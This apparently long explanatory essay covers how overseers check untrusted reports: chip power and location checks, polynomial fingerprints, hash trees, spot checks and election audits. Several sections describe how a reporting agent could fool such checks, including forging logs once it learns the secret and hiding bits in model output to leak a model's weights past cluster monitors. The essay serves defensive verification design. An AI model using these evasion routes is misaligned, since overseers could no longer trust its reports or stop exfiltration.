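The last two steps rest on assumptions about the company. The researchers measured part of a transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, running on real text. It used about five times as much energy per operation as multiplying zeros. It is sensible to assume that hidden work would use a similar amount, but the study tested only two configurations, and a company might find useful work that uses less. A different assumption, that the hidden work is training an advanced model, doesn't require observing the clock. Such training probably needs a 16-bit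 format, which would lower the bound from 1.16 to 0.66.

All these figures are for a single chip. In a data center, the company also chooses how to spread its declared work over thousands of chips, and nobody has yet derived a bound for that case.

### Signal delay and declared location

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers move some of them to forbidden countries after the sale. A regulator may therefore want to check whether a chip declared to be in Malaysia is really there. GPS is of little use because its signals often fail to reach equipment inside data centers and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends measuring how quickly the chip answers a message.

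A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip combines the number with a secret key and sends back a reply that only a holder of the key could produce. Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its reply in advance. *Quantum position verification* gives the general rule that if the reply comes back after time t, and no signal travels faster than c, the device is within tc/2 of the landmark.

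Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. In a round trip of 10 milliseconds, a signal can cover at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers from the landmark.

This limit is one-sided because a reply can be delayed but can't arrive sooner than light allows. The chip needs time to compute its reply, internet traffic takes detours, and the chip's owner can hold the reply back. In one of IAPS's examples, a packet sent from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 kilometers, although the direct distance is about 7,500. A chip that answers after 10 milliseconds may therefore be in the next building. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that officials can rule out that a chip is farther away than its intended buyer.

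A long delay therefore does not prove smuggling. A regulator can instead require owners to prove that their chips are close to a landmark in a permitted place, and investigate any who cannot. The landmarks need to be close enough to the chips to exclude the nearest forbidden territory. IAPS gives the distance from Seoul to Qingdao in China as about 600 kilometers, and from Gdansk in Poland to the Russian city of Kaliningrad as about 100 kilometers. A landmark in Seoul could exclude Qingdao if the reply took less than 6 milliseconds, and one in Gdansk could exclude Kaliningrad if the reply took less than 1 millisecond.

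Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, faster than light travels in fiber, so a cautious regulator would use the radio speed as the limit. A delay of 10 milliseconds would then allow a distance of 1,500 kilometers, and the thresholds for Seoul and Gdansk would fall to 4 and 0.67 milliseconds. IAPS points out that nobody can beat this stricter test, but expects honest owners to fail it often, perhaps in more than half of cases, because ordinary connections are too slow. The stricter test therefore improves soundness but reduces completeness, unless the regulator installs more landmarks close to the chips.

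Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers might also shorten the delay by using private fiber connections. This can defeat a system that converts delays into distances at typical internet speeds. If signals usually cover 100 kilometers per millisecond, such a system would place a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip about 500 kilometers away. A smuggler with a direct cable could get the same delay from 1,000 kilometers away. But the cable removes only detours and congestion, so it does not defeat a system that already assumes the fastest possible signal.

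A more serious weakness is that the test locates the key, which may not be inside the chip. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the key. The key could then stay on a small computer in the permitted country while the chip is taken elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by physical characteristics of the hardware instead, and their method recognized up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests. The landmarks also need protection, since a smuggler who controls one can invent its measurements. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a protocol that still works if some landmarks are compromised.

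Location checks of this kind are close to wide use. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a basic version already works on NVIDIA's H100 chips. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The checks begin only when a data center installs and connects the chips, so they would miss chips that smugglers divert during shipping.

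In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism against diversion. Signal delay is one of about four options in the bill (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The government would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In November, Congress was negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defense legislation. The US chip industry's association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

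On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. It combines signal delays with other data from the servers, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports.

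A chip seller that also runs the system for checking its chips has a commercial interest in the result. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, therefore recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks. It considers measuring signal delay, then physically inspecting suspicious cases, the most practical way to verify locations. But it expects the method mainly to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, and it argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate.

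### Night lights and reported economic growth

For power and signal delay, engineers can measure the physical relationship or derive it from theory. An economy's output is much more loosely related to the light it emits at night, but satellites observe the whole world, and a government cannot edit their images. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez used these images to test official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces.

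Growing economies usually become brighter at night. Martínez compared reported GDP with night lights in 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and asked whether the relationship differed between democracies and autocracies. His statistical model removed permanent differences between countries, such as motorway lighting, and changes that affected all countries in the same year, such as a new satellite. He could then estimate how much a country's reported GDP rose when its lights became brighter.

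Suppose a 10 percent increase in light goes with 3 percent more GDP in every country, but autocracies multiply their growth by 1.35 before reporting it. Their reported GDP would rise by about 4 percent for the same increase in light. A researcher who knows neither the true growth nor the multiplier can estimate the exaggeration by comparing how steeply reported GDP rises with light in autocracies and elsewhere. Martínez found that it rose more steeply in autocracies and concluded that they overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35 percent. At that rate, a government whose economy grew by 4 percent would report 5.4 percent.

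The conclusion holds only if light and true output are related in the same way in both groups of countries, and they may not be. An autocracy might grow through heavy industry or public investment that adds little light, which would make its honest GDP figures look exaggerated. Martínez found that differences in economic structure, development and many other characteristics did not explain the pattern. The pattern was also stronger when governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints on doing so. This makes dishonesty a more convincing explanation, although no list of characteristics can rule out every other explanation.

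Economists have also criticized the satellite data. Gibson, Olivia and colleagues show in *Which Night Lights Data Should We Use in Economics, and Where?* (2021) that the older satellites, which supplied the data for the 1990s and 2000s, produced blurred images, could not distinguish between very bright places, and lacked consistent calibration. Data from these satellites are a poor guide to GDP outside cities. Random errors in the measured light make its relationship with GDP look weaker than it is. If these errors were larger in democracies than in autocracies, the measured relationship could differ between the two groups even if every government reported GDP truthfully.

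Even if the estimate is right, it does not show which figures are false. Suppose honest growth figures typically differ from the prediction based on lights by three percentage points, and an autocracy adds one point to its own figure. Nobody could distinguish that one point from ordinary variation. But in the average of 400 independent figures, the typical error shrinks to 3/√400, or 0.15 points, so an exaggeration of one point is obvious. Figures from the same country or year are not fully independent, so a real study needs more of them.

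China shows how far a country can depart from the average. In *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017), Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin used night lights to weight various Chinese economic indicators. Their results were consistent with the economy growing faster than official statistics reported. An economist who reduced China's reported growth by the average exaggeration of autocracies might therefore have made the figure less accurate.

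### Using several instruments together

A second instrument is most useful when the trick that defeats the first does not work on it. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the men set up non-working replicas of the missing servers, with serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. The replicas could not have answered a landmark's message, because they had no working chips with the right keys. Conversely, a smuggler who extracted a key might pass the delay test, but an inspector would find no working chip at the declared address.

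Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend constant delay checks, periodic video inspections, and visits to sites where the other methods reveal something unusual. They also suggest ordering owners to deliver particular chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This too relies on a limit to travel speed, since an owner who has smuggled a chip abroad would struggle to bring it back in time.

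In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways to check how countries use AI chips: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data traveling between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each could be sufficient if fully developed. But in their plan, inspectors using power meters would also rerun parts of the declared work on trusted computers and check that the declared computations add up to the total the sensors indicate. The figures from Kimpson and colleagues show how much the power meter depends on these checks, and that rerunning the work is not enough without the clock speed.

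*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes devices that record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a group of chips, which could add a check on what the chips computed. But neither these devices nor power meters reveal a data center that inspectors do not know about. Avellar and Grunewald recall that international nuclear inspectors once relied heavily on checking individual facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1990s. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are more likely to find an undeclared site.

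A power reading leaves a range of possible totals. A second power meter would not narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the energy per operation and the overhead. An antenna that revealed the clock speed would narrow it. A trusted measurement of the overhead would also narrow it, reducing the lowest bound in the table from 0.059 to 0.030.

With signal delay, each additional landmark can directly narrow down a chip's location. Suppose two landmarks are 1,600 kilometers apart and a chip is within 1,000 kilometers of both. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, an area 400 kilometers wide along the line between the landmarks and about 1,200 kilometers long. The owner can enlarge this area by adding delay but cannot move it away from the chip's true position. If the circles did not overlap, the regulator would know that a landmark was faulty or that copies of the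 key were in different places.

Data from more countries and years would make the estimate of average bias in reported growth more precise, but would not narrow the range for any one country's figure. Narrowing that range would require separate evidence about the country's economy, such as other countries' records of trade with it.

These differences affect what a verifier can do with a suspicious declaration. An inspector can reject a declared workload if the power reading is above the band, because no honest run could have used so much energy. A regulator can confirm that a chip is near its declared location, but a slow reply justifies only an investigation. An economist can discount the growth that autocracies report as a group, but a country's lights alone are not enough evidence to accuse its government.

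## Secret random fingerprints of the whole record

An enormous number of false logs would match a fixed 20-bit signal, and an agent that knows how the signal works can look for one. The company can remove this advantage by having the sealed device choose its calculation at random and keep the choice secret until the agent has handed over its log. Just as many false logs would still match, but the agent would not know which ones.

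### Random parities

In the simplest version, the device tosses a coin for each of the million operations and marks the operation if it lands heads. It then records a single bit indicating whether the number of yes entries among the marked operations is odd or even. The company later computes the same bit from the agent's log, using the same coin tosses.

Suppose the log is false about operation 417,203, and perhaps about others too. Whatever the other coins show, marking operation 417,203 changes whether the log's bit agrees with the device's. The bits therefore agree for exactly one of that coin's two results, and the false log passes with probability 1/2. This holds however the agent chose the log, as long as it did not know the coins. With b independent bits the probability falls to 2^(−b), which for 20 bits is just under one in a million.

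That is the chance that a false log passes. The chance that a passing log is false also depends on how often agents lie. If half of all logs were false, about one in a million passing logs would be false.

The drawback is the size of the secret. Twenty bits of this kind need 20 million coin tosses, twenty times as much data as the log.

### Polynomial fingerprints

A polynomial gives a similar guarantee with a much shorter secret. The device uses a large prime number p, which can be public, and picks one secret number r at random between 0 and p − 1. It writes each yes as 1 and each no as 0, treats the entries a₁, a₂, … as coefficients, and computes

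F(r) = a₁ + a₂r + a₃r² + … + aₙrⁿ⁻¹,

keeping only the remainder after division by p.

If a log of four operations has the true entries yes, no, yes, yes, and p = 101, the fingerprint is 1 + r² + r³. The agent instead reports yes, yes, yes, no, which gives 1 + r + r². If r is 5, the true log gives 151, which leaves remainder 50 when divided by 101, and the false log gives 31, so the company rejects the report. The difference between the two polynomials is r³ − r, or r(r − 1)(r + 1), which is zero modulo 101 only if r is 0, 1 or 100 (100 is equivalent to −1). The lie therefore succeeds for 3 of the 101 possible secrets. At r = 0 the fingerprint is the first entry, and at r = 1 it is the total number of yes entries, both fixed signals that an agent could easily match.

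The same reasoning works for logs of any length. Two different logs of n entries differ by a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1. For a prime p, such a polynomial is zero for at most n − 1 of the p possible values of r, so a false log passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For a million entries and p = 2^61 − 1, this bound is about one in 2.3 trillion.

The device can compute F(r) as the operations happen, storing only r, the current power of r and the running total, which take up 183 bits. The short secret makes the error larger. The polynomial's error is about 2^(−41), while a 61-bit signal made of random parities would have an error of 2^(−61). The prime p must also be much larger than the length of the log, because if p were only just above a million, the bound would be close to one and would guarantee almost nothing.

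### Checking a matrix product

A verifier can also use a random choice to catch a wrong calculation without repeating it. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Computing C in the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In a check that Freivalds published in 1977, the verifier picks a list s of n random zeros and ones, calculates Bs and then A(Bs), and compares the result with Cs. This takes only about 3n² multiplications.

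*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains why the check works. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row j and column k. Once the other numbers in s are fixed, row j of (AB − C)s can be zero for at most one of the two possible values of the k-th number. A wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/2, just as a false log passes a random parity, and 20 independent trials reduce this to less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, 20 trials take about 6 billion multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product.

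More trials are not always better. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also considers a reviewer with limited effort who asks a language model for the intermediate results, which may be inadequate even if the product is right. In its example, only five trials work, because four leave too much risk of error and six reject too many correct products.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) used the check to speed up a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that is trustworthy but slow. The enclave sent its matrix multiplications to an untrusted graphics chip and checked the results. It processed 6 to 20 times as many inputs per second as when it calculated everything itself. The random numbers in the check can come from a larger range than zero and one. If each can take |S| values, a trial misses a wrong result with probability at most 1/|S|, so one trial with a million possible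 values is about as good as 20 trials with two.

Freivalds' check saves no work when a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step multiplies a large matrix M by a single list of numbers x, and multiplying M by a random list takes as long as calculating Mx. The user could recalculate a few randomly chosen entries of the result, but would probably miss a single wrong entry.

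*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) solves this by encoding M in advance with an error-correcting code. The code turns any error in the result, however small, into errors in at least a fixed share δ of a longer list. If the user checks t random places in that list, the chance of missing all the errors is at most (1 − δ)^t. With this method, a laptop and a desktop computer used a remote server to run the open model Qwen3-32B and generated text 81 to 270 times as fast as they could alone. The main drawback is that the user has to store the encoded matrices.

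Both systems first convert the model's numbers to integers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its results and the checks need exact equality. In the tests by Tramèr and Boneh, this conversion reduced the models' accuracy by less than 0.5 percent.

The verifier also needs access to the matrices. A company that keeps its model secret might publish a hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the hash does not let the verifier multiply the hidden weights by a random list. The verifier needs the weights themselves, authenticated disclosures of them, or another kind of proof.

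### Access, secrecy and reuse

The company's device must process every operation. If 1,000 operations use a second outgoing line that the device does not observe, the agent can report anything about them. If the company gives each block of 1,000 operations its own fingerprint, an accidental misreading affects only one block, and a mismatch narrows the search to the 1,000 operations in that block.

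The agent must fix its log before it learns r. If the entries were byte counts rather than yes/no, an agent that knew r could lower the first entry by r and raise the second by 1, and F(r) would stay the same. With yes/no entries, the agent would have to search for a set of changes that keeps F(r) the same. But about 64 entries offer enough combinations, and an efficient search takes several billion steps, which a single server can manage. Freivalds' check has the same weakness, because its error bound applies only to a wrong product that the server fixed before the verifier picked the random list. Once the agent has delivered its log, the company can safely publish r, but it needs a new secret for later operations.

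Reusing a secret is safe only if the agent learns very little from each check. Suppose the company keeps r secret but publishes the device's value of F(r). The agent knows the true log, so it can solve for r and narrow it to fewer than a million possibilities. The company should therefore announce only whether a log passed. If the agent then submits q false logs, the chance that any of them passes is at most q × n/p, which is about 4 × 10^(−10) for a thousand attempts.

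Tramèr and Boneh rely on a similar bound when their enclave reuses one secret list for many calculations. Using the list n times raises the error at most n-fold. Merbaum and colleagues object that a reusable secret can leak over repeated queries. Their method stores only public tables and makes a fresh random choice for each check.

Sometimes the device has to send its fingerprint over a line that the agent can read. Wegman and Carter solved this problem in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981). The sender hides each fingerprint by combining it with a fresh random number that only the sender and receiver know. The two can then keep the same secret function for many messages, as long as they never reuse a random number.

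### Public hashes and hash trees

Secrecy is impractical if many people need to check the log, or if the agent's owner wants to check the device. A cryptographic hash function, which is a public calculation with an output of, say, 256 bits, avoids this problem. Finding two records with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, and nobody knows a feasible shortcut, so the agent can be allowed to know the function from the start. But the company has to assume that the agent's computing power is limited and that the function has no undiscovered weakness, while the polynomial bound holds without either assumption.

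A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets the company check single entries as well as the whole log. The device hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. A million entries need 20 levels. The company keeps only the 256-bit root. To prove its answer for operation 417,203, the agent sends the entry and the 20 neighboring hashes on the path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The company recalculates the root from these and checks that it matches. An agent that changed the entry could pass only by finding two inputs with the same hash at some level. The same root works for any number of lookups, and Thaler identifies such reuse as a typical advantage of methods that assume limited computing power.

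If the device computed the root from the traffic, the root is a trusted signal about what happened. If the agent computed it from its own log, the root is only a commitment, so the agent can no longer change the entries, but they may have been false from the beginning.

Thaler describes an even simpler method, which uses digital signatures. As each operation passes, the device signs the operation's number and its yes or no, then gives the signed entry to the agent to store. To answer a question about an operation, the agent must produce the signed entry, which it cannot forge. This works well for past events, whose entries don't change. If entries could change, the agent could present an outdated one with a valid signature.

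### One message of help

Suppose a small device reads the million entries as they go by, cannot store them, and is told only afterwards which operation to look up. Alone, it would need about a million bits of memory. *Annotations in Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2012) shows that a single message from an untrusted helper can greatly reduce the memory needed, even if the helper has unlimited computing power.

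The device divides the log into blocks and keeps a fingerprint of each, computed with the same secret r. When it needs an entry, the helper sends the whole block that contains it. The device computes the block's fingerprint, compares it with the one it kept, and reads off the entry if they match. Larger blocks require less memory but a longer message, as these figures for 61-bit fingerprints show.

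| Number of blocks | Helper's message | Memory for fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 bits | 61 bits |
| 100 | 10,000 bits | 6,100 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 61,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 100 bits | 610,000 bits |

Dividing a log of n entries into √n blocks of √n entries balances the two requirements. A device that tolerates an error of up to 1/3 can use much shorter fingerprints, about 13 bits each for blocks of 1,000 entries.

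No method with a single message can do much better. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that the length of the message times the device's memory must be at least proportional to n. If a method uses an h-bit message and v bits of memory, the device could run about h independent copies of it, enough to reduce the chance that any particular false message convinces most of them to 2^(−h)/3. The device could then do without the helper by trying all 2^h possible messages and checking whether any convinces most of the copies that the entry is a yes. If the entry is a no, the chance that any message does so is at most 2^h × 2^(−h)/3, or 1/3. The device could therefore look up entries without help, using about h × v bits of memory. Since looking up entries without help is known to require memory proportional to n, h × v must be at least proportional to n. Trying every message would take impractically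 long, but the bound is only on memory.

The helper can also prove facts about the whole log. Suppose the device sees a list of which operations opened customer files, and later a list of which ones sent data out. A counter for each list would give only a range for how many operations did both. To find the exact number, the device treats each list as a grid of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each column defines a polynomial whose values at the points 1 to 1,000 are the column's entries. The device keeps only the value of each polynomial at a secret point r, which is 2,000 numbers for the two lists.

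The helper multiplies the two polynomials for each column, adds up the 1,000 products, and sends the result, a polynomial with up to 1,999 coefficients. The device checks this polynomial's value at r against the numbers it kept. If they agree, the device adds up the polynomial's values at 1 to 1,000 to get the number of operations that did both. A false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than 1,998 points, so with p near 2^61 it passes with probability below 10^(−15).

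*Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2014) shows that if only m of the n entries are yes, the memory and communication needed can depend mainly on m instead of n. This helps with internet traffic, where the possible addresses vastly outnumber those in use. Allowing many rounds of questions reduces the memory and communication exponentially, according to *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011).

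### Fingerprinting an AI cluster's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) applies public hashes to an entire data center. The design is meant for a possible international agreement under which an operator must show inspectors that its AI chips ran only declared work. Devices on every line between the cluster and the outside world would hash the content of all traffic in both directions. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the traffic.

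Secret fingerprints would not suit this arrangement, because neither side trusts the other's hardware. The operator wants to be sure that the devices send the inspectors only hashes, so an optical splitter gives it a copy of everything on the inspectors' line. Because the hash function is public, the operator can recalculate each hash.

The devices also remove ways for the operator to hide messages. They overwrite unused or freely chosen fields in the packet headers and release packets on a fixed schedule. Where a field has to be random, each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the device combines them, so neither side controls the result.

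Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes. The operator must send the corresponding inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which reruns the work, reconstructs the traffic and checks that the reconstructed traffic produces the same hashes. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

For a cluster of 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the data center's cost. Hashing every packet separately would add 200 petabytes of hashes. Hashing packets in larger groups would reduce this, but the facility would then have to rerun more work for each challenge, up to a whole month's work if it made only one hash a month.

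Very short messages are a risk for the operator, because inspectors could guess the text and check the guess against its hash. If a packet contained a single token and nothing else unpredictable, inspectors would have only about 200,000 possibilities to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text in a month, and suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

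The hashes show what crossed the monitored lines, but not whether the declared work was permitted or whether the data center can communicate in other ways. Radio signals, power lines and even heat could carry information out. The design also does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic.

The largest known gap is in the text that the AI models write. Rerunning a model does not always give the same output, because small rounding differences can change which token comes next. If the inspectors tolerate such differences, the operator can use them to hide about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could then leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the models' calculations exactly repeatable would close this gap, and some developers have released software that makes them repeatable. Faked hardware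 failures could also carry information, but only about a kilobit a day.

Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device. Even if it works as planned, it will make the results of secret work harder to get out of the cluster but won't directly prevent the work. An operator could still run a large undeclared computation whose useful result is only a few bits long. To detect that, inspectors would need to monitor the traffic between the chips or account for how the chips spent their time.

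## Random spot checks of a report fixed in advance

A secret fingerprint requires a device that processes every operation as it happens. A company without such a device can still spot-check the log afterwards. Checking a very small part of the log can show that most of it is true.

### The sampling formula

Suppose a share ε of the entries is false. A randomly chosen entry is then true with probability 1 − ε, and k independent choices all land on true entries with probability (1 − ε)^k. The chance that at least one check finds a false entry is therefore

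1 − (1 − ε)^k.

If 1 percent of the entries are false, 299 random checks miss all of them with probability 0.99^299, or just under 5 percent, so the company has about a 95 percent chance of catching the agent. This probability does not depend on the length of the log, so 299 checks work as well for a billion entries as for a million. If a fraction ε of the entries are false, the company needs about 3/ε checks for a 95 percent chance of detection and 4.6/ε for 99 percent.

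If all 299 entries match, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the log's entries are false. It can't conclude that the whole log is true, because 299 checks would have only a 0.03 percent chance of finding a single false entry in a million.

In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) used random sampling to check whether a server still holds a customer's file. The customer asks about a random set of blocks and keeps only a small, constant amount of data to check the answers. If the server had lost 1 percent of the blocks, checking 459 random blocks would reveal the loss with 99 percent probability, however large the file.

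### Fixing the report before the sample

The formula holds only if the agent commits to its log before the company chooses which entries to check. The agent can do this by handing over the log or sending the root of a hash tree. If the agent knew the 299 choices beforehand, it could report only those operations truthfully, and its chance of being caught would fall from 95 percent to zero.

The test is also weaker if the agent may withdraw a log that fails, call it a draft, and submit another. If 1 percent of the entries in each log are false, each log has a 5 percent chance of passing, so after 14 attempts the agent has probably succeeded. The company should treat the first mismatch as final, or at least investigate it before accepting a new version.

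People who rely on the result also need to know that nobody manipulated which items were checked. Election officials can roll dice in public and use the numbers to seed a random number generator, as Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) describe in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*. Anyone who watched the dice can then work out which ballots belong in the sample.

### What an untrusted report adds

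Suppose the company wants to know, to within one percentage point, what share of the operations sent data out. It could estimate this from randomly chosen network records, but if the true share is near one half, it would need about 9,600 of them for 95 percent confidence. If it has a log, it can calculate the share from the yes entries, then check 299 entries chosen at random from the whole log against the network records. If all 299 match, it can conclude with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the log's entries are false, so the calculated share is off by less than one percentage point.

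The log saves so much work because the company can check each record against a specific expected answer. Without the log, the company has to average thousands of yes-or-no answers before the random variation becomes small. If the log is true, every record matches it, so there is no variation to average out.

Election audits use the same advantage. In many elections, voters mark paper ballots and machines count them. The machines' results are an untrusted report, which officials can test by reading some of the ballots by hand. Bernhard and colleagues call such a procedure a *risk-limiting audit* if it meets two conditions. If the announced winner is wrong, the audit must lead to a correction with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the risk limit, often 5 percent. If the announced winner is right, the audit must never change the result. With a 5 percent risk limit, officials could meet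 both conditions by counting every ballot by hand in a randomly chosen 95 percent of elections, but a useful audit has to do much less work when the winner is right.

The simplest method, *ballot polling*, uses only the paper ballots. If the winner's margin is μ, as a share of all ballots, then the winner's expected lead in a sample of s ballots is sμ (*DiffSum*, 2015). The lead typically varies by about √s between samples. At a margin of 1 percent, a sample of 10,000 ballots should show a lead of 100, but chance alone could easily produce a lead that large in a tied election. In *ClipAudit* (Rivest, 2017), officials therefore stop sampling only when the lead exceeds β√s, where β is a constant that depends on the risk limit and the number of ballots. The expected lead reaches this level when sμ = β√s, or s = β²/μ², so halving the margin quadruples the sample.

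In a *ballot comparison* audit, the machine must also supply a record of how it read each ballot. Officials first add up the records to confirm that they give the announced result. They then pick records at random and compare each one with the ballot it describes.

Suppose there are N ballots, the reported margin is a share μ of them, and the announced winner tied or lost. The records must then overstate the winner's lead by at least μN votes. One false record can overstate it by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner, so at least a share μ/2 of the records must be false. The probability that k random checks miss them all is at most (1 − μ/2)^k. At a margin of 1 percent, 598 checks reduce this to 5 percent. The number of checks needed grows with 1/μ rather than 1/μ², so halving the margin only about doubles the sample.

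Real audits need somewhat larger samples because they must tolerate a few harmless errors. In *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) simulated audits with a risk limit of 5 percent and a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round.

| Margin | Ballots needed without individual records | Ballots needed with individual records |
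|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 10,000 | 263 |
| 2% | about 22,000 | 395 |
| 1% | about 89,000 | 1,020 |
| 0.5% | about 354,000 | 2,537 |

The guarantee holds even if the records come from a hacked machine. The audit ends quickly if the records are accurate. If they are wrong enough to change the winner, the checks will probably reveal mismatches, and officials will continue until they have counted every ballot.

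The savings also depend on how detailed the records are. If the machine reports only a total for each batch of ballots, officials have to count a whole batch to check one number. For a 1 percent margin in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues estimated that officials would have to count more than 500,000 ballots if they had only batch totals, but around 1,200 if they had individual records. Georgia's officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in their 2022 audit, and Stark (2023) calculated that his method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300.

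### Missing and invented records

Officials who use the machine's records to choose which ballots to check can never choose a ballot that has no record. Fuller and colleagues give an example with 100 ballots in two batches. One batch contains 49 votes for candidate W and the other contains 51 votes for candidate L, so L won. The machine leaves out four of L's ballots and reports that W won 49 to 47. All 96 records are correct, so officials could check every one without finding an error.

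Picking from the paper ballots instead has the opposite weakness. If the machine adds four fake records for W, it can report a result of 53 to 51. Every real ballot still matches its record, so officials who start from the ballots never check the fake records.

The company faces the same problem if the agent leaves an operation out of its log. Checking the remaining entries would never reveal the omission. To detect it, the company needs a trusted count of the operations, or it has to pick operations from the network's own records and look for each one in the log.

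Election officials usually prevent this kind of fraud with a *ballot manifest*, a list of how many ballots each batch contains. They can't take these counts from the machine they are auditing, and errors in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit. Many officials therefore count the ballots in every batch by hand. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this would take nearly 14,000 hours for California's 16.1 million ballots. Comparing 263 ballots with their records would take less than five hours.

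The paper ballots must also be intact. If someone added, removed or altered ballots before the audit, even a full hand count would give the wrong answer. Bernhard and colleagues therefore recommend checking the seals, storage records and voter lists before relying on the ballots.

### A rough trusted count and an exact untrusted one

Fuller and colleagues propose a cheaper way to obtain a manifest. Officials can estimate the size of a batch quickly by weighing it, but the estimate is too rough for a close election. The machine supplies an exact number, but nobody can trust it. Their method uses the rough number to test the exact one:

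1. Officials weigh every batch or measure the height of the stack. In the main calculations, each estimate has to be within about 4.9 percent of the true number of ballots.
2. They compare the machine's count for each batch with the estimate. If any of them differ by more than 4.9 percent, the test fails. If none do, every machine count is within 10 percent of the truth, because 1.049 × 1.049 is about 1.10.
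3. They pick batches at random, giving each batch a chance proportional to the machine's count, and count the chosen batches by hand. If any hand count differs from the machine's by more than a small tolerance, the test fails. For a batch of 100 ballots, the two counts must be identical.
4. They audit the ballots as usual, but assume a smaller margin and a stricter risk limit to allow for errors that the test may have missed.

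If the batches with errors above the small tolerance contain a share p of the ballots the machine reported, k random picks miss all of these batches with probability (1 − p)^k. The same formula gives the probability that k spot checks miss all the false entries in a log.

Officials need both tests. Weighing would not reveal a 3 percent error, which could change the winner of a close contest. Random picks alone would rarely land on a batch of 10,000 ballots if the machine reports only ten. The weights rule out large errors in every batch, and the hand counts show that smaller errors are uncommon.

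For California at a 3 percent margin, officials would count about 21,000 ballots by hand instead of 16.1 million. The stricter final audit would require them to compare 836 ballots with records, up from 263. The whole audit would take about 32 hours, making it 438 times as fast. Ballot polling would be 27 times as fast. The benefit shrinks in closer elections, and at a 0.5 percent margin the comparison audit would be 41 times as fast.

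These savings are estimated from a model of how long each task takes, not measured in a real election. The guarantee also requires the weight estimates to be within the stated limit for every batch, not just on average. A single miscounted batch can make the test fail even when the announced winner is right, so the method gives up some completeness to save work.

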